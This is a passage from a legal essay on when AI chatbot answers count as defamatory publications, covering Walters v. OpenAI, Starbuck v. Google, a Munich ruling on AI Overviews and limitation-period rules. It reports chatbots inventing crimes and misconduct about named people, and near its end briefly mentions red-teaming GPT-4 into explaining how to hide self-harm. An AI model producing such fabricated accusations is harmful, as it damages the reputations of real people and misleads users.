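In defamation law, a statement to just one person can count as a publication. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, rejects some people's argument that a chatbot's reply to one user is too private to count in The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*. Defamation law has always covered personal letters, telephone calls and notes on a former employee's job record, any of which may have a single recipient. Unlike defamation, the related American claims for disclosing private facts and for placing someone in a false light require the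 statement to reach the public at large, or so many people that it is practically certain to become public knowledge.

Publication requires that someone communicate the statement intentionally or negligently. A writer who carelessly leaves a defamatory note where others can see it has published it, but a writer has not published a note that someone unexpectedly finds in the writer's desk. A firm that offers a chatbot plainly intends its answers to reach the people who ask. The firm may not know that a particular answer is false, but that bears on fault, a separate element.

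As mentioned above in connection with the new Restatement, Robert Post thinks that a person publishes a defamatory statement only if they know the content of what they pass on. Nobody at a deployer reads an answer before the software sends it, so on a strict reading of Post's view, a false answer might have no publisher. But Post was discussing libraries and platforms, which pass on other people's words, while a deployer's software produces new ones.

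The first defamation suit against a generative AI company involved exactly one reader. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, was writing about a real lawsuit over firearms and asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. After several failed attempts he received an invented summary, according to the media law blog Inforrm. It described the lawsuit as one against Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights advocate, for fraud and embezzlement, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The court at first refused to dismiss the case, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), one of OpenAI's law firms. On 19 May 2025, however, Judge Tracie Cason gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds:

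- Meaning. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as a statement of fact. Riehl knew ChatGPT's limits and had seen several warnings about errors. He also admitted that he had not believed the summary, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes.
- Fault. Walters could prove neither negligence nor actual malice. Gibson Dunn, which also represented OpenAI, says he had no evidence that the company knew the user would receive a false answer, or recklessly disregarded the risk. It had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them, which the court thought was enough to rule out negligence.
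- Damages. Walters could not show any loss for which he could recover money.

None of these grounds depended on the answer having only one reader. The second is the broadest, because it could apply to almost any false answer. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, the opinion implies that a company that takes steps against false answers can never have actual malice. The judge also declined to hold a company liable for every falsehood just because its model is known to produce them.

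The warnings were important to the first ground, and defendants now rely on them regularly. A disclaimer affects how a reader understands a statement, but the reader has still received the statement. Rosalind English points out in *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) that American law has long allowed claims over damaging statements even when it was obvious that they might be false, as with repeated rumours. A general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes is therefore a weaker defence than Riehl's own disbelief, and few future defendants will be able to show that the reader disbelieved the output.

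In England, a claimant with Walters's facts could show publication but would probably lose for a different reason. Inforrm doubts that a statement to one person who did not believe it could cause the serious harm that the Defamation Act 2013 requires.

### Readers whom nobody has named

Walters could name the only person who read the output about him. Starbuck, who is suing in Delaware, says millions of people have read the outputs about him, but he has not named any outside his own circle. His complaint lists 22 outputs from twelve different days between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including five on 14 August. Some accusations appear only once, such as the claim that he pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment after a shooting. Others recur, and four outputs, on 15, 20, 21 and 27 August, place him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

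Google argued that Starbuck had not said who received any of these outputs, or in what circumstances. Adams disagreed, relying on three allegations. Starbuck said that his children and colleagues had received the outputs. He also said that two people, whom he did not name, approached him in 2025. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other believed that he had taken part in the riot. He also alleged that Google's AI had generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users.

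Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the AI's figure of 2.8 million users while complaining that the AI constantly made things up. But at this stage of a Delaware case, a judge asks only whether the alleged facts are possible. Judge Adams thought it possible that the system tracks its users, had counted them correctly and had not been manipulated into giving the number. From this she inferred that at least some of the 2.8 million had received the listed outputs, not just some other falsehood about Starbuck.

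The inference was enough to let the case proceed, but the chatbot's figure for how many people it has misinformed is very poor evidence. The chatbot generated that figure word by word, just as it generated its statements about Starbuck, and nothing in the opinion indicates that it could consult Google's logs. The logs would be much better evidence. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the two people who approached him would eventually have to be named and questioned.

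Google had also relied on *Walters* and its own disclaimers. Adams replied that the Georgia judge had decided that case after the parties exchanged evidence, whereas she did not yet know which warnings any reader had seen. Delaware also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, only that a third party would understand it as defamatory.

Google assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams expressly took no position on whether such claims are viable. She also decided no limitation question, because Google's three arguments concerned damages, publication and actual malice, not time. If the limitation period for each listed output runs from that output's own date, Google had little reason to raise the issue, because the oldest was less than ten weeks old when Starbuck sued on 22 October 2025.

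### Whose statement the answer is

Courts treat credit bureaus as publishers even though they send reports only on request, which weakens a deployer's argument that the user is responsible for an answer because he asked for it. The user receives the answer, and a recipient does not publish a statement to himself. The argument is stronger when the user supplies the accusation. Someone who types "write a story in which my neighbour is a thief" has composed the defamatory part and can hardly be misled when the software repeats it. If he then shows the story to other people, he publishes it.

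Deployers also argue that the words come from someone else. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. English thinks section 230 is unlikely to protect AI companies, because their programs compose text instead of quoting existing sites. The Delaware court did not need to decide this argument, given what Google assumed for its motion. A Munich court has examined the underlying question of authorship in much more detail, under German law.

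The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. On 20 January 2026, a search for a Munich publishing business and the word *Betrugsmasche* ("fraud scheme") produced an overview that began "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. Another search six days later gave a similar result. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, but an overview on 10 February still made much the same accusations. On 28 May, the regional court granted an interim injunction (LG München I 2026, case 26 O 869/26).

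German law distinguishes two kinds of responsibility here, which Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, translates as direct and indirect interference. An ordinary search engine that links to a defamatory page is only an indirect interferer, and must act once someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges classed Google as a direct interferer because they considered the overview its own statement. They gave several reasons:

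- The overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, from the "characteristics" of the supposed fraud to advice on what to do about it.
- It contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. The source it cited first was a law firm's warning about a different business, which did not mention the publishers.
- Google had introduced the feature, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it.
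- People need search engines to find their way around the internet, which is why German courts spare them a general duty to check what they link to. They can manage without the overviews.

The judges also worried that some people harmed by false statements would have nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, a person harmed by a subtler falsehood might have no one to sue at all. Google replied that readers could follow the links and check. The judges compared such readers to people who see only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is responsible for a headline that makes complete sense on its own, even if an article inside corrects it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

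The reasoning about invented accusations is stronger than the reasoning about headings and structure. A faithful summary of a defamatory web page also has its own wording, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the search engine has adopted the page's content. When no source contains the accusation, a court could attribute it to nobody else.

The injunction prohibits Google from repeating eight accusations about one publisher and seven about the other in the form the overviews presented them. The accusations include luring customers into subscriptions, demanding money that customers had already paid and changing names to avoid being identified. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for the company's managers, with detention limited to two years in total. The order also applies outside Germany. The judges refused to prohibit two other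 statements. One was that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector. This was not damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers had not shown it to be false. The other statement appeared in neither overview.

Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* quotes a company spokesperson's statement that the decision is "not yet final." The decision is also a first-instance ruling on interim relief, so it carries limited weight even within Germany.

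Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of similar summaries. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained that a search engine's AI features named its brands when users asked for cheap imitations. The court held that the operator did not steer the content of the summaries and only provided the technical conditions for presenting other people's material. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker, describes this view as closer to how AI search works in practice. But the Berlin court was applying trademark law, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant used the mark in its own commercial communication. Both rulings can be right, because a company can make a statement without using it to advertise itself.

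Vetrugno counts three other German decisions, from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, as agreeing with the Munich one, and reports that the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. This count is somewhat generous because, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, the Frankfurt court accepted only in principle that Google could be liable, and dismissed the claim because the overview was not false when read in full.

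The UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) reports that no British court had ruled on AI defamation by November 2025. It suggests that a firm that operates the system and exercises editorial control may count as a primary publisher there. Together, these authorities support the second premise fairly well for a firm that runs its own model, but they don't support treating a developer as the speaker when it has only published weights that somebody else runs.

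### Words that did not exist before the question

The most serious objection to the third premise is that the falsehood was already in the model. On this view, the developer fixed the weights on the release date, and later answers only reveal what those weights contained, much as a reader may open a book years after it was printed.

Unlike an unopened book, which already contains its sentences, a model's weights contain probabilities. In Ms Lind's case, 98 answers in 100 do not mention a conviction, and nobody could have read the accusation in the released file. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Hyde*. It declined to date the wrong from the credit bureau's careless procedures because no report existed at that point.

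The facts of the German cases lend support to treating each AI answer as a new publication. The Berlin judges recorded that the search engine generates a new summary for each query, so its answers cannot be reliably repeated. The Munich overview of 26 January accused the publisher of billing people after telephone calls that never took place, an accusation that did not appear in the overview of 20 January. Overviews also depend on web pages that may not have existed when the developer released the model.

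If the time limit for suing over every answer ran from the model's release, claims could also expire before the answers existed. Google merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024. If a court treated that as the only relevant release and applied a one-year limit, Starbuck's time to sue would have ended in February 2025, six months before the first output on his list. A legislature can choose that result by enacting a repose period, but it would be odd for judges to reach it through a rule about publication, since publication requires a reader.

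The objection is stronger when the model almost always gives the false answer. Suppose a model reports the same false conviction in 99 answers out of 100, however the question is worded. The software still samples each token, but the result is hard to distinguish from a stored sentence. A court might fairly say that the developer released that statement with the model. Whether the third premise holds is therefore partly a question of fact that depends on the error rate, which could be measured from the deployer's logs.

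### One edition or many answers

Even newly composed answers could belong to one mass communication if a court thought them similar enough. English argues that publication happens each time an AI program responds to a prompt. She relies on a comment to § 577A, which explains that separate editions and broadcasts each reach a new group and "the repetition justifies a new cause of action". The comment gives her some support, but less than she suggests, because it explains why an evening edition is separate from a morning one but leaves open whether a single answer is more like an edition or like one copy of it. The general rule of § 577A supports her position better, since it treats each communication as separate unless an exception applies.

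Volokh argues that even if defamation required a wide audience, AI answers could meet the requirement, because a firm may distribute a statement to many people at different times and with some variation. He compares this to a web page, which is public even though it reaches its readers one by one. He made the comparison to show that AI companies can be liable, but a deployer could use it against the fourth premise, because courts have relied on the same feature of web pages to give their publishers a single limitation period.

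Adams's opinion contains similar material for the defence. She wrote that the alleged 2.8 million users widened the defamation "to a mass scale", and she compared Starbuck to a claimant suing over mass publication, who does not have to describe how each reader came across the statement. She was explaining why he need not name his readers yet, but Google could still quote the passage in a later dispute about time limits. Starbuck would then have to explain why he treats his audience as a mass to prove that people read the statements, but as separate individuals to count his claims.

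He has a reasonable explanation. The audience in *Firth* was large and, more importantly, received one fixed document. An injured person could find that document, read it and sue. The Massachusetts court refused to help Wolsfelt partly because a search for his name would have turned up the article. If Ms Lind searched for her name, she would have a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The answers other users read about her are as hidden as the reports in *Musto* and *Swafford*.

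Deployers can also point out that nobody decides to repeat the accusation each time a chatbot answers. New York courts look for a separate decision to reach a new audience before they find a republication. But they use that test to decide whether a publisher has reissued an existing statement. A credit bureau also decides in advance to answer lenders' requests, and the judges in *Hyde* still treated each of its reports as a distinct event.

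The concern about endless lawsuits is stronger, since a popular chatbot might produce thousands of false answers about one person. But separate publications don't require separate lawsuits. Starbuck put all 22 outputs into a single count of defamation. A court could require a claimant to sue over all past answers at once while still giving each answer its own date. That would prevent a flood of lawsuits but not provide finality, because new answers would lead to new claims. The fourth premise seems right under existing rules for private chats, at least in states that follow the credit cases, but it is much less secure for public search summaries.

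### Copies, paraphrases and repeated questions

A deployer may save an answer and send the identical text to the next person who asks the same question, which is cheaper than running the model again. The third premise then fails for every copy after the first. The saved text resembles the report in *Firth*, and the deployer could plausibly claim a single limitation period for it, starting when the first user received it. The deployer would lose that single period once the software discarded the text and generated a new answer. A court might still hesitate if the copies went only to users in private chats, because the person described in the text could not find it on a public page.

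Paraphrases are much more common than exact repetitions. Starbuck's four outputs about the Capitol riot make the same accusation, presumably in different words. New Jersey's *Petro-Lubricant* test would treat such variations on an edited web page as one publication, but it assumes that the publisher has changed a continuing publication. If each answer is a separate communication from the start, similar wording doesn't matter, because § 577A treats even an exact repetition as new. A court therefore has to decide the fourth premise before it can tell whether paraphrasing matters.

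English law covers paraphrases more directly. Section 8 of the Defamation Act 2013 applies a single limitation period to a statement and any later ones that are "substantially the same", but only if the first was published to the public or a section of it. A deployer would have to argue that an answer to one user meets that condition because anyone could have asked. If that argument fails, section 8 does not apply and each answer has its own one-year limitation period.

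One user may ask the same question ten times and receive the accusation in each answer. Under the Restatement's general rule, these are ten publications, even though the reader is the same. The nine repetitions add little to the damages, since the reader already thinks badly of the person after the first answer. But they could matter if the first answer is too old to sue over and the tenth is not. A claimant's friend could ask the question again to create a fresh claim, as the Duke of Brunswick's agent did by obtaining a back copy of a newspaper. Courts that dislike this tactic can award token damages or, in England, find no serious harm.

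Answers in one conversation can also change each other's meaning. According to Starbuck's complaint, the chatbot Gemma produced accusations of sexual misconduct on 14 August 2025, then an answer calling them a fabrication, and later that day similar accusations again. Someone who read all three would have read a libel, a retraction and then another libel. It would make sense to judge such a conversation as a whole, however many publications it contains.

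Search summaries shown to thousands of people are the best candidates for treatment as a single publication. Many readers see them without choosing to consult an AI, and customers may act on them, as Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says its customers did. If the search engine displays one stored text to everybody, that text is close to an online article. If it composes a new summary for each search, as the Berlin judges found, the summaries lack an article's fixed wording but can still reach a similarly large audience. A sensible compromise would treat summaries containing the same accusation as one publication while they remain continuously on display, and count a materially different accusation as a new publication. No such rule follows from *Walters*, *Starbuck* or the Munich judgment.

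Google told the Munich court that its overviews vary and that the disputed ones no longer appeared. The judges granted the injunction anyway, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the statements again. They thus treated repetition as a wrong worth preventing in itself. But an injunction concerns future conduct, so the ruling does not determine how many claims for damages arise from past answers or when those claims expire.

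Finally, if the subject questions the model herself and only she reads the answer, it is not a publication, because it cannot change what anyone else thinks of her. Adams recognised that Starbuck might have been the only recipient of some outputs, but declined to assume so at such an early stage. Starbuck's complaint attributes some of the answers of 15 August to a third party's queries, and those have a better chance of counting as publications than answers to his own questions. The subject's own tests still have some value as evidence. If Ms Lind asks 200 times and four answers falsely say she was convicted, she has shown that other people who asked probably saw such answers too.

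### Ms Lind's time limits under each rule

Ms Lind has one year to sue, and no discovery rule delays the start of that period. If the release of 1 March 2025 is the publication, her suit of 1 June 2026 is three months late. If a court required at least one reader, the period would start with the first false answer. At 10 false answers a month, the first should have come within a few days of the release, so her suit would still be late.

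If each answer is a publication, about 120 of the 150 false answers fall within the limitation period. Ms Lind must leave out any answers to her own questions.

If each version is a publication, she is just as late on 1 June 2026. The second version starts a new one-year period on 1 September 2026, but she has no new claim until it gives somebody the false statement. At 2.5 false answers a month, this should take about 12 days, though there is an 8% chance that it doesn't happen in September.

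The date she sues therefore affects her claim differently under each rule. The table shows the average number of false answers she could still claim for if she sues only once, on the date shown, and the firm releases no third version.

| What counts as the publication | Suit on 1 June 2026 | Suit on 1 December 2026 | Suit on 1 October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each version | 0 | about 8 | 0 |
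| Each answer | about 120 | about 98 | about 30 |

By October 2027 the second version is more than a year old, so the version rule bars her claim again, even though users are still receiving the accusation. Under the answer rule she can sue for as long as the false answers continue, but each month she waits, she loses her claims over the oldest ones.

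## What the provider learns after publication

Even if Ms Lind sues in time, she must prove that the firm was at fault. When it released the model on 1 March 2025, nobody there had heard of her. Suppose that on 1 June 2026 she sends the firm an official certificate showing that she has no convictions. The firm then knows that the accusation is false, but its model will repeat it to about 30 more users before the second version appears. Those answers help her prove fault only if a court considers what the firm learned after the release.

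### Fault on the day of first publication

American courts have mostly judged a website publisher's fault as of the day the statement first appeared. In the New York Appellate Division's *Rainbow v WPIX, Inc* (2020), a teacher called Starlight Rainbow sued a television station whose website had accused her of bullying a fifth-grade pupil. The accusations were about another teacher with the same surname. The reporter had got the first name from the pupil's mother, and the judges thought it reasonable to trust her. Rainbow demanded a retraction in August 2014, but the station left the article up for nearly seven months, until she sued. The judges found that the station had no legal duty to correct it, and thought a claim for the months after her demand would conflict with the single publication rule.

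The Seventh Circuit also ruled against a public figure in *Pippen v. NBCUniversal Media, LLC* (2013). Several news organisations had falsely reported that the retired basketball player Scottie Pippen had filed for bankruptcy, and he emailed them to say that he had not. The judges, applying Illinois law, held that an email sent after publication could not show what the publishers knew when they published. Pippen argued that websites are easy to correct, so each day that a publisher knowingly leaves a falsehood online should count as a new publication. The judges replied that book publishers can also stop distributing a falsehood, by pulping unsold stock, yet courts had still given books a single publication date. Illinois law requires a "conscious independent" act for republication, and keeping a website running does not meet that requirement.

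In *Is there a duty to reconsider a report after its subject claims it is false?*, the lawyer Paul Alan Levy writes that he had long assumed that defamation is complete at first publication, so a later duty to retract makes no sense. *You Can't Unring the Bell*, published by the defence lawyers' association IADC, adds that a claimant who wants a statement taken down needs an injunction.

### Volokh's two replies

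Volokh (2021), in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, imagines two reporters who are about to post stories that name the wrong teacher. The teacher leaves each of them a voicemail with convincing evidence of the mistake. One reporter listens before posting her story and posts it anyway, while the other listens just after posting his and leaves it up. Both stories do the same harm and both reporters now know the truth, but under the courts' approach only the first reporter is liable.

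His first reply to the courts is that a claim does not accrue until there is fault. If a station publishes in March after reasonable research and learns of its mistake in August, the claim accrues in August.

If the claim accrues in August, as this reply implies, the limitation period should start then too, and a letter sent ten years after publication could create a new claim. Volokh does not want that result, since he favours starting the period at the first posting.

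Volokh's second reply avoids the problem by separating the time limit from the question of fault. Suppose an article appears on 1 January 2025, its subject proves it wrong on 2 January, the publisher refuses to change it, and the subject sues on 10 January. The suit is well within a one-year limit, and the evidence is fresh. Volokh would count what the publisher knew on each of those days, because it could have corrected the article on any of them. This reply is better because it gives publishers a date after which they can't be sued, without excusing what they knowingly do before then.

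Volokh also relies on § 577(2) of the Restatement. Under that section, a person who knows there is defamatory matter on property under their control, and who intentionally and unreasonably fails to remove it, is liable for its "continued publication". The standard example is a bar owner who leaves graffiti about a woman on the lavatory wall. Volokh sees no reason to treat the owner more leniently when the owner wrote the words.

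The Seventh Circuit rejected this reading in 2023 in *National Police Association, Inc. v. Gannett Co., Inc.* (FindLaw). A charity had sued over articles reporting that police departments called its fundraising letters a scam. The judges noted that the official comment compares § 577(2) to a landowner's duty to deal with a danger "created by another", and concluded that it covers only other people's statements. The comment does support that conclusion. But section 230 already shields websites from most claims over other people's statements, so on the judges' reading § 577(2) has almost no effect online.

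Volokh's proposed duty is narrow. It covers publishers' own statements and arises only once the subject has told the publisher of the error. The publisher is then liable if it knows the statement is false or probably false, can change it, and fails to do so promptly. If the subject is a private person, the publisher is also liable if it should have known. Publishers would not have to monitor old articles for errors. Volokh admits that a determined complainant could wear a publisher down with repeated demands, and suggests that a statute might limit how often such demands count. Few courts have accepted his view, but he cites a federal judge in South Carolina who in 2007 refused to let a newspaper rely fully on its defence for reprinting a news agency's article, because the newspaper had later learned of the errors.

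### Repeating a statement after a warning

The same courts take warnings seriously when the publisher does something new. In September 2018, *Esquire* published an article by Ryan Lizza about the family farm of Devin Nunes, then a congressman. Nunes sued a year later, saying the article falsely implied that he had conspired to hide the farm's use of undocumented workers. In November 2019, during the suit, Lizza posted a link to the article on Twitter and told readers, "I've got a story for you."

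In *Nunes v. Lizza* (2021), the Eighth Circuit dismissed Nunes's claim over Lizza's original article because Nunes had not adequately alleged actual malice, but it let him continue with his claim over Lizza's later tweet linking to the article. A bare link is usually not a republication, but Lizza had allegedly tweeted it to reach new readers, and by then he knew from the lawsuit that Nunes denied the accusation. The judges quoted a Restatement comment that a court may treat repetition after such a warning as evidence of recklessness.

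Nunes eventually lost because the Eighth Circuit held in *Nunes v. Lizza* (2025) that he had not proved any financial loss. The court did not decide whether Lizza had acted with actual malice. The 2021 ruling therefore shows only that repeating a statement after a warning can get a claim past the first stage.

An older case that Volokh cites is closer to a chatbot's situation. A telephone company printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear" in its Yellow Pages. In 1983 a Georgia court held the company liable for continuing to distribute the directory after learning of the mistake. The company kept handing out copies much as a deployer keeps returning answers.

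### Leaving a statement up in England

English claimants don't have to prove that an author or newspaper owner knew a statement was false. In England, a warning matters mainly when someone else wrote the statement, because a person who leaves the words in place after being warned can become a publisher of them.

The rule comes from *Byrne v Deane* (1937), a case about a verse posted on the wall of a golf club. The club did not allow notices without its secretary's consent. All three judges found evidence that at least one of the club's two owners had published the verse by leaving it up, although the majority did not think the verse was defamatory. One judge asked whether a defendant who fails to remove a statement has "really made himself responsible for its continued presence".

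Payam Tamiz relied on this rule against Google, which hosted a blog called London Muslim. In April 2011, anonymous readers posted comments about him there, including accusations of drug dealing and theft. The trial judge compared Google to the owner of a wall that strangers had covered in graffiti overnight. The Court of Appeal, in *Tamiz v Google Inc* (2013), preferred to compare the blog service to a notice board whose terms Google set and from which it could easily remove a notice. Google was not responsible for the comments before the complaint, but a court might infer that it had become a publisher if it left them up for more than a reasonable time afterwards. Google took over five weeks to deal with two of the comments, which was arguably too long. Tamiz still lost because the likely damage over such a short period was trivial, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Can Google be sued for the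 content of blogs on its platform?* (2013) explains.

A deployer that counts as the author of its model's answers would not benefit from this rule, since it would be a publisher whether or not it had been warned. The rule matters more to firms with a smaller role, such as a website that offers another company's chatbot. Much would depend on whether the firm can remove the accusation. The Court of Appeal distinguished the blog service from Google's search engine, where offending words are harder to suppress. A website with a filter that reliably blocks an accusation is like the owner of the notice board. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over other people's copies, so it is hard to see how it could be responsible for the "continued presence" of a statement in them.

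### What Ms Lind's letter changes

If each answer is a publication, Ms Lind does not need Volokh's argument. She can accept the rule in *Rainbow* and *Pippen* that courts judge fault as of the day of publication, because each false answer has its own publication date. On that view, the firm published the July 2026 answers after it had read her letter.

| What counts as the publication | When the court judges the firm's knowledge | Effect of the letter of 1 June 2026 |
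|---|---|---|
| The release | 1 March 2025 | None |
| The release, with Volokh's duty to correct | On any day when the firm could correct the model | None, because the year for suing ended on 1 March 2026 |
| Each version | 1 March 2025 and 1 September 2026 | It counts against the second version only |
| Each answer | Whenever a false answer reaches a reader | It counts for about 30 answers from the first version, then 2.5 a month |

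The release rule almost eliminates claims that require actual malice. At release, a developer can know that its model sometimes invents crimes, but it will rarely know that the model will invent one about a particular person. Volokh's duty would help someone who complained during the first year, but not Ms Lind, who learned of the false answers too late.

Under the answer rule, recklessness may be hard to prove, because American courts define it as a high degree of awareness that a statement is probably false. After reading the letter, the firm still expects 98 out of 100 answers about Ms Lind to be harmless, so it could argue that it never believed any particular answer was probably false. The judge's wording in *Walters* might support this defence. According to the Delaware Superior Court, she found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer in question "would probably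 be false".

But defamation law concerns the accusation, which the firm knows is false. The firm can also be almost certain that it will publish the accusation again, because with the first version the chance of a month without a false answer is about 1 in 24,000. A newspaper that knowingly printed a libel in 2% of its copies could not defend itself by pointing to the other 98%. Ms Lind is also a private person, so in most states she only has to show that the firm was negligent.

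### Google's warnings about Starbuck

Robert Starbuck says he warned Google repeatedly before its AI produced any of the 22 outputs in his complaint. In December 2023 he learned that Bard was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. On 13 December he posted about this on X, tagging Google's chief executive and one of its chief scientists. A Google employee contacted him that day, and they corresponded by email. He posted again on 22 February 2024, two weeks after Google merged Bard into Gemini, this time tagging a senior director in the AI divisions, who then began following him on X. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

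Google's legal department received further letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first output in his complaint appeared two days after the August letter.

Starbuck is a public figure for this motion, so he must prove actual malice. Google objected that he had not disclosed what his letters contained and had sent them to lawyers rather than to the engineers responsible for the AI. The Delaware Superior Court thought it possible that the letters identified all 22 statements and reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. That possibility was enough at this stage. Google also suggested that the two people who had asked Starbuck about the accusations might have read them before his letters arrived, but Judge Adams declined to assume this.

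The Bard complaints are weaker evidence because they concerned an older product and statements over which Starbuck is not suing. Adams still refused to disregard them completely. Google had cited no binding authority that such complaints are worthless, and it had combined Bard with Gemini, so the two might not be as separate as it claimed.

The judge compared the dates of the warnings with the dates of the outputs, as if each output were a separate publication. If the release of Gemini in February 2024 had been the only publication, letters sent in 2025 would have come too late to show actual malice. But Google had not raised that argument, so she did not have to decide it.

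When the suit began, Volokh wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* that continuing to publish after actual notice might be enough for actual malice. Starbuck also alleged that Gemini had admitted to an engineered bias against him, but Volokh gave that allegation no weight. The knowledge required for actual malice must be the company's, and a chatbot's statements about its maker are not evidence of it. Adams allowed the supposed admission to support the claim for now, which is hard to justify except by the very low standard she had to apply. Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss that standard in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), whose summary calls Delaware's pleading rules "unusually permissive". At trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice.

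### Whose knowledge counts

American courts require a claimant who sues a company to prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, these are usually the reporter and the editors who handled the story. They decided what to print, and a court can examine what they knew at the time.

Nobody at a deployer writes or approves individual answers. One team may have trained the model, another may write the system prompt, and a third may set the rules for the output filter, while managers decide whether to keep the service running. A complaint usually goes to a support desk or to the lawyers. The lawyers may know that a statement is false but have no access to the filter, and the engineers who can change it may never have seen the complaint. A court may therefore be unable to find one person who had both knowledge and control.

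Google's objection about its legal department relied on this division of labour. Adams replied that creating and managing such AI tools is "certainly a team effort", and that she could not yet rule out that the legal department included the people responsible. Her reference to people who police the outputs suggests a workable approach: since nobody writes the answers, responsibility falls on those who can stop them and those whose job is to pass complaints on. If the second group were left out, a firm could protect itself by keeping complaints away from its engineers. Courts can already partly address this, because deliberately avoiding the truth can count as recklessness.

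A complaint alone does not prove that a statement is false. People often deny accurate reports, and courts have held that a bare denial need not make a publisher doubt its story. But a reporter can compare the denial with her notes and go back to her sources. A deployer usually has no notes or witnesses to support its model's statement, and if the model cited a source, an employee can check within minutes whether it exists. An unsupported accusation should therefore be harder to stand by after a denial than a researched article.

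### When the model rewords the accusation

Suppose Ms Lind's letter quotes one sentence: "A court convicted Lind of fraud in 2019." The firm blocks that sentence, and the model then tells users that she "served time for swindling investors". The firm has not received a complaint about those words, but it knows that she has no convictions, so it knows the new sentence is also false. Courts ask whether the publisher knew the accusation was false, however it was worded.

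But the letter does not cover every accusation. In *Tamiz*, the Court of Appeal dated Google's notice separately for each comment, because Tamiz had complained about one in early July, another on 8 July and a third on 22 July. If the model next accuses Ms Lind of assault, her letter about fraud gives the firm a reason to investigate but does not prove the firm knew the new accusation was false. Similarly, if Starbuck's two letters mentioned only sexual misconduct, they would be much weaker evidence that Google knew its AI's October accusation about a shooting was false.

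Since paraphrases are so common, an engineer who blocks only the exact sentence can expect the accusation to return.

### Complaints about an old version

When the firm replaces the model with a second version in September, it still knows that Ms Lind has no convictions, but it may not know that the new version also accuses her.

Testing could then work in the firm's favour. If an employee asks the second version about her 50 times, there is a 78% chance of seeing no false answer, and the firm may honestly believe the problem is solved. That belief would make actual malice hard to prove until someone complains again. It would be a weaker defence to negligence, since 50 questions are too few to reliably detect an error rate of 0.5%. A firm that released the new version without testing it on a known complaint would be in a worse position on both malice and negligence.

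Starbuck's complaints about Bard may show that Google knew its AI tended to invent things about him, but they are poor evidence that anyone at Google knew the specific claim that he had shot a man in the leg was false.

### Knowing only that models make things up

Every large developer knows that its models produce false statements. Walters argued that this knowledge, together with OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT as a research tool, amounted to actual malice. The Georgia court rightly disagreed. Newspaper editors also know that some of their stories will turn out to be wrong. If general awareness were enough, a developer would be acting with actual malice every time its model made a mistake, and the requirement would have no effect.

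English courts reached a similar result for shops in a 1932 case, which the Court of Appeal later cited in *Tamiz*. Woolworth had sold remaindered American magazines, one of which contained a libel. The company was not liable because nothing about that magazine should have made it suspicious, and it had no duty to check each magazine.

Knowledge of a specific pattern of errors can be enough to show fault even if the claimant has never complained. A deployer might learn from its own tests that its model often attributes crimes to people who share a surname with a convicted criminal. If it then stops testing to avoid finding out more, a court could treat that as deliberate avoidance of the truth. General knowledge that a model makes errors matters more in a negligence claim, because a firm that knows of a risk must take reasonable care to reduce it. A firm that had neither worked to reduce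 errors nor warned its users could not rely on the defence that succeeded for OpenAI on this point in *Walters*.

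## Whether releasing the model is itself the wrongful act

Before releasing a model, a developer may know how often it invents facts about people, even if the developer has never heard of Ms Lind. That knowledge matters little in defamation law, where courts look for fault over a particular accusation. Product liability depends on whether the product was safe enough when the developer put it on the market. A court that treats a model as a product may therefore find that the developer committed the wrong by releasing it, before anyone typed a question.

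### One decision behind many answers

The developer makes many of the important choices before release. It selects the training text, decides how strongly to reward refusals and tests the result. Henderson and colleagues describe red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output so that engineers can reduce it. They report that OpenAI's testers found that early versions of GPT-4 readily answered a question about hiding self-harm from other people. A developer that released a model in that state would accept a known type of harm, even though it could not know which users would suffer it.

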